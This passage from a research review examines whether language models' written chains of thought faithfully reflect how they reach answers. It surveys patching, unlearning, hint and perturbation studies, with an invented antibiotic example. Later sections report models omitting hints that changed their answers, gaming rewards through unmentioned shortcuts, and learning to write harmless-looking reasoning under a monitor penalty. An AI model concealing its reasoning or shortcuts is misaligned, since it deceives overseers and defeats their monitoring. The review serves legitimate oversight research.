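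Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, built such a test from chains of lookups. A prompt in their style might include the facts "The guide of Velm is Torsk" and "The rival of Torsk is Grunkum", and ask for the rival of Velm's guide. The names are invented, so the model cannot know the answer from training. The model writes "Step 1: Torsk" and "Step 2: Grunkum", then answers "Grunkum". They used 50 tasks of each length, from two lookups to six.

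For each step, the researchers wrote a second version of the prompt with one fact changed. For example, Velm's guide might become Pellin. Both versions also state that Pellin's rival is Ostrav, so if the model uses step 1, substituting Pellin at that step should make it answer Ostrav.

They ran the second version and saved the states at the tokens where the model wrote "Pellin". They then reran the original prompt with "Torsk" still in the text of step 1, overwrote the states there with the saved ones at one layer, and let the model write the rest. A patch counted as a success only if the final answer was Ostrav. The table shows the results for Qwen3-4B, a small open model, with the patches at layer 8 of 36.

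| Intervention | Predicted answer |
|---|---|
| Patch the stated step | 76.9% |
| Patch a random place instead | 11.3% |
| Patch the fact in the prompt | 83% |
| Edit the text of the step | 88.2% |

Patching the fact in the prompt, before the model writes anything, shows roughly the largest effect a patch can have. The paper reports that patching the stated step had about 96% of this effect, although the printed figures give 93%. Two further controls also gave the expected results. Patches made after the model had answered never changed the answer. When the copied name came from another task and did not occur in the prompt, the model gave that name as its answer in only 1% to 15% of cases, so the patches did not usually work by inserting the copied name directly into the answer.

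The effect of changing the step disappeared by layer 20, apparently because the relevant information from the step had already reached later tokens at lower layers.

Qwen3-4B's success rate stayed between 75% and 79% however many lookups the task required. The smaller Qwen3-1.7B's rate was 54.8% overall and fell from 68% on two-lookup tasks to 30% on six-lookup tasks. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that the weaker model's steps become decorative as problems get harder. But part of the fall may be due to the last step of each chain, which the number of patches shows they included. That step names the answer, so the model only has to copy it, and it makes up half of the steps in a two-lookup task but a sixth in a six-lookup task. Even if every patch to a last step succeeded, the rate for the other steps would have fallen from about 37% to about 16%. The smaller model also produced a correct,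 properly formatted chain on only 120 of the 250 tasks, so the 30% figure probably rests on few chains.

### Why editing the text had a larger effect

When the researchers changed "Torsk" to "Pellin" in the text of the step, Qwen3-4B gave the predicted answer in 88.2% of cases. Of the steps given both tests, 111 passed only the text edit and 14 passed only the patch, so the pass rate was 11.4 percentage points higher for the text edit. The gap was 20.2 points on two-lookup tasks and 6.6 points on six-lookup tasks.

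Text editing may overstate how much the model normally depends on a step. Suppose the model has already found Grunkum internally and would have ignored step 1. After the edit, the text contains a name that doesn't fit, and the model may reread that name and continue the lookup from there. The edit would then have caused the dependence it was meant to measure. This is most likely on short tasks, which a model can do without writing anything, and the gap was largest on those tasks.

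But the patch may also understate the dependence. A patch at layer 8 leaves the original name in place at the layers below, where later tokens can still attend to it. If the two names have different numbers of tokens, the patch may cover only part of the original. In both cases, the model could keep its original answer even though it relied on the step. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane acknowledge that the patch is imperfect and that the model can see a text edit but not a patch. Their design can't show how much of the gap comes from each cause.

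They recommend treating the results of text editing as upper bounds on how much the answer depends on the reasoning steps. But in Kang and colleagues' addition problems, text editing understated this dependence because the model paid less attention to a number that looked wrong.

### What a state contains and what the model uses

Patching can also reveal information that the model never used. Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, had two small open models solve school arithmetic problems step by step. They copied the state at one token of the chain into a second run, in which they prompted the model for only the answer. Llama 3.1 8B solved 84.6% of the problems with a chain and 8.7% without one. At least one patch led to the correct answer in the second run for 99.5% of the problems, including most of those that the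 model had got wrong with its chain.

The "at least one" criterion is easy to satisfy because the researchers tried every token of the chain at every other layer, which allows about 1,600 attempts for a 100-token chain in this model. Single patches succeeded between about 20% and 31% of the time, depending on the layer's depth. When the researchers replaced the successful patches with random numbers of the same overall size, 20.7% still worked.

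The pattern of successes also suggests that many patches worked without delivering a finished solution. In Llama 3.1 8B, patches from verbs succeeded 41.8% of the time, compared with 13.2% for patches from the numbers in a calculation. Patches from the first quarter of the chain worked better than those from the last quarter, where the model has usually finished the calculation. Patches from verbs and names often made the model write out its reasoning despite the instruction to give only the answer, so they may have worked largely by restarting the written reasoning. Either way, the experiment shows what a state can do in another run, which may differ from what it did in the run that produced it.

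### Unlearning the knowledge behind a step

Patching does not change the model's parameters, so the model may still recall a fact from training after a researcher has overwritten the step that states it. Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, try to remove the fact from the model itself.

The researchers have the model write a chain of reasoning and split it into sentences. For each sentence, they take a fresh copy of the model and train it briefly to make that sentence less likely. The training changes only one set of weights in each layer, which earlier research had linked to stored facts. It targets only nouns, verbs, adjectives and numbers, so that the model can still write reasoning in general. A penalty keeps the model's predictions on four unrelated steps close to what they were. The researchers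 then ask the altered model the original question and have it answer without writing a chain. They count a chain as faithful if unlearning at least one of its steps changes the answer.

To check that the unlearning worked, they measure its efficacy, the proportional fall in the step's probability:

$$E = \frac{p_{\text{before}} - p_{\text{after}}}{p_{\text{before}}}$$

The average ranged from 19% to 72% across four models and four sets of multiple-choice questions. The altered models gave the same answers as before on at least 94.8% of unrelated questions from the same set, and their scores on a general exam hardly changed.

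The table shows how often the answer changed on two of the question sets, and how often it changed when a mistake was inserted into the text of a step instead.

| Model | OpenbookQA: unlearning | OpenbookQA: mistake | StrategyQA: unlearning | StrategyQA: mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 44% | 18% | 31% | 32% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 69% | 46% | 71% | 48% |
| Mistral 7B | 60% | 36% | 48% | 30% |
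| Phi-3 mini | 46% | 38% | 22% | 50% |

Unlearning changed more answers than text edits did in 12 of the 16 combinations of model and question set, and Tutek and colleagues suggest that text edits may underestimate faithfulness. But the two tests measure different things. Unlearning tests whether the answer a model gives without a chain depends on the knowledge behind a step. It doesn't test whether the model uses the written step, because the final prompt doesn't contain one. A model could write a chain it never uses and still pass, if the chain states knowledge that its direct answer depends on. For the same reason, the test only covers questions that the model answers the same way with and without a chain.

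This also limits what unlearning can show about documents. In the antibiotic example, unlearning might remove the fact that amoxicillin is a penicillin. But the patient's allergy is in the note, so the model can still read it there even after thoroughly unlearning the sentence about it in its chain.

Tutek and colleagues consider their rates a lower bound. If the answer stays the same, the unlearning may have failed, the model may have had another valid way to reach the answer, or the chain may be unfaithful. Phi-3's low rate on StrategyQA could be due to failed unlearning, since efficacy was also lowest there, at 19%.

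Side effects could instead make the rates too high. Llama 3.2 3B changed 3.9% of its answers to unrelated OpenbookQA questions after unlearning a step. A typical chain has eight steps, and one changed answer is enough for the chain to count as faithful. If the side effects were independent from step to step, they alone would change an answer in about 27% of chains. They are probably not independent, because they will mostly affect questions on which the model was already unsure, so the true figure should be lower. Side effects are still a reason to doubt the 69% in the table. The researchers also found that stronger unlearning changed more answers, with a correlation of about 0.93, and took this as a sign that the chains were generally faithful. But stronger unlearning also caused more side effects, which would produce the same trend.

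Participants rated how well individual steps supported the model's answer, and their ratings correlated only weakly (0.15) with the effect of unlearning those steps.

### Training on one measure and testing on another

Tutek and colleagues call their measure parametric because it changes the model's parameters, and they call tests that edit the text contextual. The two kinds of test can give different results for the same chains. Zaman and Srivastava applied both to chains that led to a hinted answer without mentioning the hint. For Llama 3.2 3B, unlearning changed the answer for at least half of the chains they could test, whichever hint or question set they used. For Gemma 3 4B, by contrast, unlearning changed relatively few answers, and replacing the whole chain with three dots changed more.

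Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, examined whether improving one measure of faithfulness improves the other. They sampled several chains of reasoning for each question, scored them on one measure, and trained the model either to imitate the best chain or to prefer it to the worst. After training, they scored the model on all the measures. They tested three open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters on two sets of questions.

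Training on a contextual measure improved the parametric score in 40 of 48 cases (83%), and training on the parametric measure improved contextual scores in 47 of 55 (85%). Sun and colleagues conclude that the parametric measure is the more reliable training target because its gains carry over more consistently. The two rates are so close that they hardly support this conclusion on their own, and the second excludes one model that they had trained by imitation on the logic questions.

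The sizes of the gains support the conclusion better. On the logic questions, training against filler text raised the parametric score about 79% as much as training on that score directly, but training against chains cut short raised it only about 23% as much. Parametric training improved the scores for both edits in every case counted, and its gains averaged more than 80% of those from training on the edits directly.

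The contextual measures also conflicted with each other. Training a model to change its answer after an inserted mistake made its paraphrasing score worse in 8 of 12 cases. A model scores better on the mistake test by changing its answer and on the paraphrasing test by keeping it, so a model that becomes easier to disrupt can improve on one and get worse on the other. A gain on a single measure is therefore weak evidence that the chain has become a better account of how the model reached its answer. Sun and colleagues avoided arithmetic and code, where unlearning a number or an operator may damage unrelated calculations.

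### Features shared by the chain and the direct answer

*From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares a model's internal states when it answers directly with its internal states when it answers after a chain of reasoning. The paper uses a sparse autoencoder, a separate network trained to describe each internal state as a combination of a few features out of many thousands. Some features correspond to recognisable ideas, such as Chinese proper nouns or the style of an exam question.

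The model answers each question twice, once directly and once after writing a chain. The researchers take its internal state at the point where it gives the answer and list the features active in both runs. They then subtract these shared features from the state in the direct run and measure the fall in the probability of the answer *ŷ*:

$$\Delta p = P(\hat{y} \mid \mathbf{r}) - P(\hat{y} \mid \mathbf{r}')$$

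Here **r** is the original state and **r**′ is the state without the shared features. In five open models and four question sets, removing the shared features lowered the probability substantially, while removing the same number of other features, chosen at random, had almost no effect. The result held when the overall size of the change was matched. The amount of overlap between the two runs predicted Δ*p* poorly, so finding the same features in both runs does not establish that the answer depends on them.

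The largest effects usually came in the middle to late layers rather than the last one. In Llama 3.1 8B, Δ*p* could differ by as much as 0.3 between neighbouring layers. A single figure per model would hide the variation between layers. Some of the influential features had no counterpart in the text of the chain.

A large Δ*p* shows that the direct answer depends on features that are also active after the chain. Wang and colleagues treat this as evidence of a faithful chain, but a model that ignored its chain completely could also have a large Δ*p*. It would compute the answer from the question both times, so the two runs would share most of their important features, and removing them would lower the probability of the answer just as much. They also removed the shared features from the run with the chain and found similarly large effects, but a model that ignored its chain would show those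 too. To rule out that possibility, an experimenter would have to change the chain and see whether the shared features changed with it.

### Settling on an answer before the chain ends

Internal states can also suggest when the model settles on its answer. Scalena and colleagues located this point by cutting each chain after every sentence and forcing an answer. With *p*<sub>i</sub> as the model's confidence in its most likely answer after sentence *i*, the commitment boundary is the sentence that raises it most:

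$$i^* = \arg\max_i \,(p_i - p_{i-1})$$

Its position depended mainly on the model. Gemma 4 26B reached it after 13% to 23% of the chain on average, depending on the benchmark, and gpt-oss-20b after 43% to 68%. Much of the later text was hedging and rechecking, so a phrase such as "let me verify" is weak evidence that the answer was still undecided.

The researchers then changed some of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's chains for difficult competition problems. When they changed a fifth of the numbers up to the boundary and cut off the rest of the chain, the model kept its original answer 61% of the time. When they kept the whole chain and changed a fifth of the numbers after the boundary, it kept its answer 95% of the time. With half of the numbers changed, the figures were 27% and 72%. The text before the boundary matters more, although some of the difference may come from the model copying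 an altered answer from the boundary sentence. The later text added little when it was correct, but the model still used it, since changing half of its numbers changed 28% of the answers.

These results come only from problems that the model got wrong without a chain and where the chain greatly raised its confidence. A model that settles on an answer halfway through such a chain may therefore still have needed the first half. Scalena and colleagues also warn that the text after that point may have uses their test can't detect, such as supporting the next turn of a conversation.

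In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) instead use the model's internal states to detect when it has committed to an answer. They convert an intermediate state directly into token probabilities, as though it had come from the last layer, and count the model as committed once the correct answer has a probability above 0.3. They then check whether that answer has already appeared in the text. Across nine open models and seven benchmarks, the two measures agreed on 61.9% of steps.

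Li and colleagues classed 58.0% of the mismatches as confabulated steps, where the model keeps writing but the probability of the answer hardly changes. They interpret these steps as text written after the model has settled on an answer. The figure is weaker evidence for early commitment than it appears, because any mismatch with little change in the probability counts as a confabulated step. Their separate detector for early commitment, which requires the model to settle at least two steps before the text gives the answer, did not detect it in 85% of these cases. The signal also tracks only the correct answer, so it misses cases where the model has settled on a wrong one.

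The researchers also intervened on these steps. Cutting the chain at a confabulated step left accuracy 7.8 percentage points higher than cutting it at a random step. Replacing a confabulated step with text from another problem lowered accuracy by 0.2 points, compared with about 2 points for other steps. Even the other steps had little effect on average, which suggests that most chains contain enough redundancy to make up for the loss of one step.

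The results also depended on the task. Cutting at a confabulated step gave an 8.0-point advantage over cutting at a nearby step on a set of logical deduction problems, but made no measurable difference on competition mathematics or graduate-level science. On PrOntoQA, a test of formal logic, replacing the text of a supposedly empty step lowered accuracy by 8.8 points. Li and colleagues suggest that on harder tasks the model may still be computing the answer at these steps.

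A model may also lean towards an answer before it writes anything. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier on internal states to predict whether a reasoning model would call an external tool. In some cases the classifier could predict this with high confidence before the first token of the chain. Pushing the internal states towards the opposite decision changed the model's behaviour in 7% to 79% of cases, depending on the model and the benchmark, and the chain often justified the new decision.

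Such a prediction doesn't show that the decision was final, since a model can start with a preference and revise it while writing. *When Does a Language Model Commit?* (2026) therefore measures when the preference becomes stable, but does not establish whether the reasoning is faithful.

Suppose the model already strongly favours azithromycin when it starts to write about the patient with the penicillin allergy. If nothing it writes can change that preference, the chain is decorative. The allergy may still have determined the answer, because the model read about it in the note before it started writing. Replacing the allergy in the note would test this, but forcing an early answer would not. If the model instead settles on azithromycin after step 2 and then writes ten sentences of checks, steps 1 and 2 may well be causal even though most of the chain made no difference to the answer.

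## What a changed or unchanged answer shows about faithfulness

Most of these tests check whether the answer changes after a perturbation. Inferring that the chain is unfaithful from an unchanged answer, or faithful from a changed one, requires further premises, several of which are often false.

### From an unchanged answer to an unfaithful chain

Suppose an experimenter rewrites step 1 of the antibiotic chain so that the patient is allergic to latex, and the model still answers azithromycin. The argument then goes like this:

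1. The experimenter changed a step, and the answer stayed the same.
2. If the answer had depended on the step, it would have changed.
3. So the answer did not depend on the step.
4. The same goes for the other steps, so the chain is decorative.
5. A decorative chain does not describe what produced the answer.
6. So the chain is unfaithful.

Premise 2 is false if the edit doesn't change the correct answer. If the experimenter had changed the penicillin allergy to an amoxicillin allergy, azithromycin would still be the right choice, so a model that followed the altered step would give the same answer. The experimenter can avoid this by working out beforehand which answer each altered step implies.

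Redundancy is harder to deal with. Suppose the doctor's note also records that the patient had anaphylaxis, a life-threatening allergic reaction, after taking amoxicillin. If the experimenter changes only the penicillin allergy, this second entry still rules out amoxicillin. So the experimenter has to edit each entry alone and both together, as in this table of invented figures.

| Edit to the note | Probability of azithromycin |
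|---|---|
| None | 0.90 |
| Penicillin allergy changed to latex | 0.88 |
| Anaphylaxis entry removed | 0.89 |
| Both edits | 0.20 |

Editing each entry alone suggests that neither matters, but editing both lowers the probability by 70 percentage points. Testing every combination of edits takes three edited versions of the note for two entries, but 1,023 for ten. With a long patient record, an experimenter can at most edit all the entries on one subject at once.

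A model's internal computation can be redundant too. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model finding the square root of 144. The model might simultaneously recall that 12 × 12 is 144, carry out a procedure for square roots and match the question to similar ones from training. If an edit blocks one route, another can take over, which researchers call the Hydra effect. Barez and colleagues treat a step as causally irrelevant if reversing it doesn't change the model's answer. But if two steps each gave a sufficient reason to avoid amoxicillin, each would count as irrelevant by this standard, even if the model had used both.

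Premise 2 also fails when the model corrects the altered step in writing, as reasoning models often did in experiments by von Recum and colleagues and by Kang and colleagues. The answer then stays the same, but the corrected steps may well have determined it. In an example of silent repair from Barez and colleagues, a model calculates the long side of a triangle as 16 when it should be 13, then uses 13 in the next step without comment. The 13 must have come from a computation the chain doesn't show, so silent repair, unlike written correction, does support the argument, at least for that step.

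Finally, an edit may weaken the model's preference without flipping the answer. Enough repeated runs can reveal this. With 50 runs of each version, the standard error of the difference is about 7 percentage points, so a fall from 90% to 80% in how often the model gives its original answer could easily be chance. With 200 runs of each, the standard error is about 3.5 points.

Premise 4 generalises from one step to the whole chain, which is risky because a model may reach its answer early and then write many steps that don't affect it.

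Whether premise 5 is true depends on what faithfulness means. Suppose that before writing anything, the model works out that the patient is allergic to penicillin and that amoxicillin is a penicillin, and chooses azithromycin for that reason. It then writes the three steps. They don't affect the answer, so the chain is decorative, but they give the model's real reason. If faithfulness requires only an accurate description of how the model reached its answer, this chain is faithful. Barez and colleagues also require the conclusion to depend causally on the written reasoning, which makes every decorative chain unfaithful by definition. Their stricter requirement is useful in practice because nothing ensures that a decorative chain matches the internal computation. The model could write the same three steps for another patient when the answer came from memory.

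### From a changed answer to a faithful chain

Now suppose the experimenter rewrites step 2 to say that amoxicillin is suitable, and the model switches to amoxicillin. The opposite argument is:

1. The experimenter changed a step, and the answer changed.
2. The answer changed because it depends on what the step means.
3. So the step is a causal step.
4. If the steps determine the answer, the chain describes what produced the answer.
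5. So the chain is faithful.

*FaithCoT-Bench* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that researchers who perturb chains treat this sensitivity as evidence of faithfulness, because a faithful chain should have a causal link to the answer. That reason is the converse of premise 4. Even if every faithful chain has this link, an unfaithful chain may have it too.

Random variation is the simplest threat to premise 2. If a model answers azithromycin in 80% of runs and amoxicillin in the rest, two runs on identical text disagree 32% of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2). An experimenter who ran each version once would record a changed answer on about a third of such questions even if the edit had no effect. Making the model always pick its most likely token removes most of this variation but hides how close the decision was.

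The edit may also disrupt the model in general. Barez and colleagues point out that deleting or rewording a step can produce text that the model would be unlikely to write itself. Its behaviour may then become unpredictable, whatever the original step contributed, and they consider separating this disruption from the step's own effect an open problem. Predicting the new answer helps, as in the tests by Somov and colleagues and by Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane. But if there are only two drugs to choose from, a disrupted model that switches from azithromycin will always choose amoxicillin. The experimenter should therefore add a third option, such as doxycycline, and write a step that implies it. A model that follows the step will choose doxycycline, while a disrupted one might just as easily choose amoxicillin.

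An answer can also flip because of a step's wording instead of its meaning. Step 3 reads "That leaves azithromycin", and the model may repeat the last drug it named. To test this, the experimenter can replace the step with "The drug to avoid is amoxicillin", which supports the same choice but names the other drug. A model that uses the meaning will still answer azithromycin.

Even a step that passes all these checks can misrepresent how the model reached its answer, so premise 4 is doubtful too. Barez and colleagues describe a case from Lindsey and colleagues in which the prompt gave a trigonometry problem and a hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote a derivation that ended in 4. An analysis of its internal computation showed that it had worked backwards from the hint and written 0.8 as an intermediate result because 0.8 would lead to 4. Changing the 0.8 might well have changed the answer,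 since the next step used it, but a reader of the derivation would wrongly think that the model had reached 4 by solving the problem.

### Reading the chain and the answer together

An experimenter who edits the prompt learns more by examining the chain of reasoning along with the answer. Suppose the note lists only a penicillin allergy, and the experimenter changes it to a latex allergy, so that the correct answer becomes amoxicillin. The chain reflects the edit if its steps state or use the new fact.

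| Chain registers the edit | Answer flips | What this supports | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The model used the new fact, and the chain is consistent with the answer | Whether the answer came from the steps or directly from the note |
| Yes | No | The answer may not depend on the chain | Whether the chain gives another good reason for azithromycin |
| No | Yes | The fact affected the answer, and the chain leaves it out | Whether the fact bypassed the chain or shaped it without a mention |
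| No | No | The model overlooked the fact or answered from memory | Whether the answer depends on the chain at all |

All four readings assume that the experimenter has ruled out random variation and the effects of rewording.

When only the reasoning chain changes, comparing its conclusion with the model's answer can help show whether the answer depends on the chain. If the model writes that a latex allergy is no obstacle to amoxicillin and then answers azithromycin, the answer contradicts the chain and probably wasn't based on it.

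*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) gives an example of the third combination, in which a misleading hint changes the answer while the chain stays nearly the same and never mentions the hint. The paper interprets this as a shortcut from the prompt to the answer. That interpretation is reasonable when the chain hardly changes, but if the steps change a great deal without mentioning the hint, the hint may have affected the answer through those steps.

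For an irrelevant fact, such as the colour of the car, the last combination is the correct behaviour.

### Decorative, unfaithful and incomplete chains

Suppose the model chose azithromycin mainly because of the penicillin allergy and partly because the patient asked for a short course of tablets. A chain that includes only the allergy is accurate but incomplete. A chain that gives local bacterial resistance to amoxicillin as the reason is unfaithful, because resistance played no part in the choice. Either chain would also be decorative if the model would have given the same answer whatever reasoning it wrote.

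Researchers define faithfulness differently. Barez and colleagues list four requirements for a faithful chain: the steps must matter to the answer (causal relevance), the answer must depend on the stated reasoning (causal dependence), the chain must include all the critical causes (completeness), and the reasoning must meet the standards of the subject, such as logic or law (soundness). They say soundness is not strictly required, because a model can reason badly, but then call all four jointly necessary. A complete chain need not include every internal computation, but a chain that omits a critical cause is unfaithful under their definition. Zaman and Srivastava would call that chain incomplete rather than unfaithful.

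The same ambiguity affects labels that people assign by reading. Shen and colleagues had two experts label more than 1,000 chains from four models as faithful or unfaithful. The experts could judge only by signs in the text. The most common signs of unfaithfulness were skipped steps (24%) and selective explanations (20%), and both could mean only that the chain was incomplete. The experts labelled 185 of the 790 chains with correct answers unfaithful, and 189 of the 393 with wrong answers faithful, so they were not simply grading the answers.

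An omission matters most when it would lead a reader to predict the model's behaviour wrongly. Someone who reads only about the allergy will correctly expect the model to choose azithromycin for this patient, but won't expect it to prefer azithromycin for a patient with no allergy who asks for a short course.

### How often models acknowledge a hint

Experimenters use hint tests to find answers that change because of something the chain leaves out. They ask a multiple-choice question with and without a hint that favours one option. If the model switches to that option, they check whether the chain mentions the hint.

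Barez and colleagues trace the method to Turpin and colleagues (2023), who arranged the options in a prompt so that the correct one was always in the same position, such as B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose the option in that position but never mentioned the pattern in their chains of thought. When the pattern pointed to a wrong option, the models wrote detailed arguments for it, and accuracy fell by up to 36% on a set of tasks.

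Chen and colleagues (2025) tested models trained to reason, using six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Chen and colleagues also found that further training on outcomes improved these rates only modestly before they levelled off. When training taught models to exploit hints for reward, the models mentioned doing so in fewer than 2% of cases.

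Young repeated the test on twelve open-weight reasoning models, several of them from late 2025 and early 2026. He gave them 498 exam and graduate-level science questions with the same six kinds of hint, always pointing to a wrong answer. The five text-based kinds changed the answer in 10,276 cases. Claude Sonnet 4 judged that the chain of thought acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and was only weakly related to model size.

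DeepSeek-R1's rate was 74.8%, nearly twice what Chen and colleagues found. Young suggests three reasons: his hints were more explicit, the online service may have updated the model, and his judge used a broader definition of acknowledgement. The definition makes a large difference. Young also used a second method, which searched each chain for telltale phrases and passed unclear cases to a panel of three other models. The table shows the share of chains that acknowledged the hint according to each method.

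| Hint | Claude Sonnet 4 | Phrases and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model supposedly gave this answer before | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata contains this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| An automated grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| This answer comes from unauthorised access to the key | 79.4% | 88.4% |

Young concludes that models are least likely to acknowledge social pressure, such as a professor's opinion. By the second method, however, the professor's hint has the highest acknowledgment rate of any hint. This is probably because the second method accepts any chain with a phrase such as "the professor believes", while in the other method Claude had to decide whether the chain relied on the hint. A model can mention the professor and then give other reasons for its answer. The ranking of models also changes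 with the method, and Qwen3.5-27B comes seventh by one and first by the other.

Young also compared the chains with the final replies by searching both for keywords. Hints appeared in about 87.5% of the chains but only 28.6% of the replies. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young suggests that the models suppress acknowledgement of the hints in their replies. A simpler possibility is that a short reply to a multiple-choice question leaves out most of the reasoning. Either way, a user who sees only the reply would usually not find out about the hint.

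Whether a hint is right may also affect how often a model acknowledges it. Young cites work by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1, solving logic puzzles, acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time but helpful hints less than 2% of the time. A helpful hint points to an answer that the model can then derive properly, so it has less need to mention the hint.

### Whether omitting a hint is unfaithful

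Zaman and Srivastava accept that models often omit hints from their chains of thought, but object to calling this unfaithful. In their tests, the three small models omitted at least 80% of the hints that changed their answers, and nearly all of the metadata and black-squares hints. They argue that a transformer computes many things in parallel, while a chain is a single line of text, so it has to compress the computation and leave things out. Barez and colleagues start from the same mismatch between parallel computation and sequential text, and conclude that a chain is not enough to explain a model without further checks. These positions are compatible because an incomplete account can be true but inadequate for some purposes.

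Zaman and Srivastava took the chains that omitted the hint and replaced each with three dots. The answer changed in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in 60% for Llama 3.2 3B with the black squares. This shows that some of the chains affected the answer, but not that they disclosed the hint's influence.

They also tested whether a model would mention the hint if it had more attempts. They drew 128 responses to each question and kept the *n* responses that switched to the hinted answer. If *c* of these mention the hint, the probability that at least one of *k* randomly chosen responses mentions it is

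$$\text{faithful@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

averaged over the questions. With the professor's hint, the score for Gemma 3 4B rose to nearly 0.9 at 16 attempts, while the two small Llama models stayed below 0.5. With the metadata and black-squares hints, extra attempts made almost no difference to any of the three. Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, improved with all three hints, though most with the professor's.

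Zaman and Srivastava argue that more attempts would not raise the score of a genuinely unfaithful model, so they take the rising scores as a sign that the chains are incomplete. But the score rises with more attempts whenever some of the chains mention the hint. If 10 out of 100 do, the score is 0.10 for one attempt and 0.84 for sixteen, although 90% of the chains omit the hint. To the objection that the measure picks out a few favourable runs, they reply that random mentions could not explain why the score rises steadily with one hint and stays flat with another. However, different rates of random mention are enough to produce both curves, since the score after sixteen attempts is only 0.16 if 1 chain in 100 mentions the hint.

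The model that judged whether chains mentioned the hint was also unreliable. According to the researchers' own labels, only 36% of the chains it flagged as mentioning the hint did so, and it flagged only 31% of the chains that did. Even if false positives are rare in a single attempt, at least one becomes more likely over sixteen. The flat curves suggest that these errors were rare for the metadata and black-squares hints, but they may have been more common for the professor hint. The researchers repeated two of their other tests on chains with no hint-related words and reached the same conclusions, but they did not repeat the test that used sixteen attempts.

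The paper's summary attributes much of the omission to tight token limits. However, the experiment varied the number of attempts, not the length of the chains. Chen and colleagues had found that chains that omitted the hint were longer than those that acknowledged it, the opposite of what a shortage of space would produce. Young found no consistent relation between length and acknowledgement across twelve models.

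The mediation results are better evidence for Zaman and Srivastava's position, because they indicate that a hint can affect the answer partly through a chain that never mentions it. Such a chain can mislead even though it is not purely a rationalisation after the fact. For example, a reader of the hinted chain about the coin on a sea of mercury could not tell that a professor's opinion had changed the reasoning about the physics.

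Barez and colleagues reply that hint tests may overstate unfaithfulness, but that any notable amount is still dangerous. They also caution that a model could acknowledge every hint and still write other steps that contribute nothing. To measure how much researchers rely on chains of thought, they had GPT-4o classify 1,000 recent papers. It found that 21.7% of them had a method or safety argument that depended on the chain accurately describing the model's computation. Among papers on medical AI, 14 of 35 did. Many of these uses would fail if the chain left out a decisive cause, whether the chain was called unfaithful or incomplete.

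### Penalising shortcuts in the written reasoning

Training can also make models leave more out of their written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) analyses a small training run, not part of any production model, in which the reward system had access to the reasoning and penalised reward hacking that appeared there. Reward hacking means taking shortcuts that earn reward without doing the task as intended. Cheng (2026) quotes the results in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. During training, words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features associated with hacking became 26% more common in the solutions. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

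If the 26% rise reflects the number of shortcuts, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. Unmentioned shortcuts rose from about 11 to 46, and mentioned ones fell only from about 89 to 80. The penalty probably caused the change, because mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in a comparable run where the reward system had no access to the reasoning.

Compression alone can't explain this result, because the penalty encouraged the model to omit one particular kind of information. Barez and colleagues cite a similar finding by Baker and colleagues. Once a monitor's verdict on the reasoning chain became part of the reward, their models learned to write harmless-looking chains while carrying out harmful strategies. In Google's run, a developer who tracked only the hacking-related words would have concluded that the penalty was working.

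## Results on medical exam questions

Researchers often test medical reasoning with exam questions, because each has an answer key and a program can edit thousands of them. In one question from MedMCQA, a collection of Indian medical entrance exam questions, candidates choose which of four drugs prevents acute mountain sickness: acetazolamide, dexamethasone, digoxin or diltiazem. Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, gave this question to Llama 3.1 8B, which wrote a short chain of reasoning about acute mountain sickness and correctly chose acetazolamide. They then changed "acute" to "chronic". In its new chain, the model wrote that mountain sickness is "also known as acute mountain sickness" and chose acetazolamide again.

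The new chain is about the wrong disease, chronic mountain sickness, which affects people who have lived at high altitude for a long time. Doctors have also used acetazolamide to treat this disease, so the drug may still be the best of the four options, even though the chain should have changed.

### The chain-decoupling rate

Xu and colleagues made 30 kinds of edit, 17 to the chain and 13 to the question. They tested 14 models on four benchmarks: MedMCQA, MedQA, the medical questions in MMLU, and PubMedQA, which has yes/no/maybe questions about research abstracts. Their main measure, the chain-decoupling rate, covers three groups of edits to the question. One changes the patient's age or sex, another negates a phrase (so "reports fever" becomes "does not report fever"), and the third reverses a word for severity or duration, such as "mild" or "acute". The rate is the share of these edits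 that leave the answer the same and do not show up in the chain. An edit counts as showing up if the chain contains the new word or, for a negation, any negating phrase.

| Chain registers the edit | Answer flips | Share of edits |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 7.6% |
| Yes | Yes | 2.9% |
| No | No | 72.9% |
| No | Yes | 16.6% |

The table covers 10,615 edits from eleven of the 14 models. It omits GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 because the researchers had stored their answers without the chains. The eleven are open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, mostly from 2023 and 2024, and some were poor at the task. Meditron-7B answered 24% of the questions correctly, about what guessing among four options would give. Two others wrote chains of about 21 words, which left little room to mention the edit. Without those two, the rate is 68.5%. A small DeepSeek-R1 model with reasoning training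 had the lowest rate apart from Meditron's, 50.9%, mainly because its answers often flipped without any mention of the edit.

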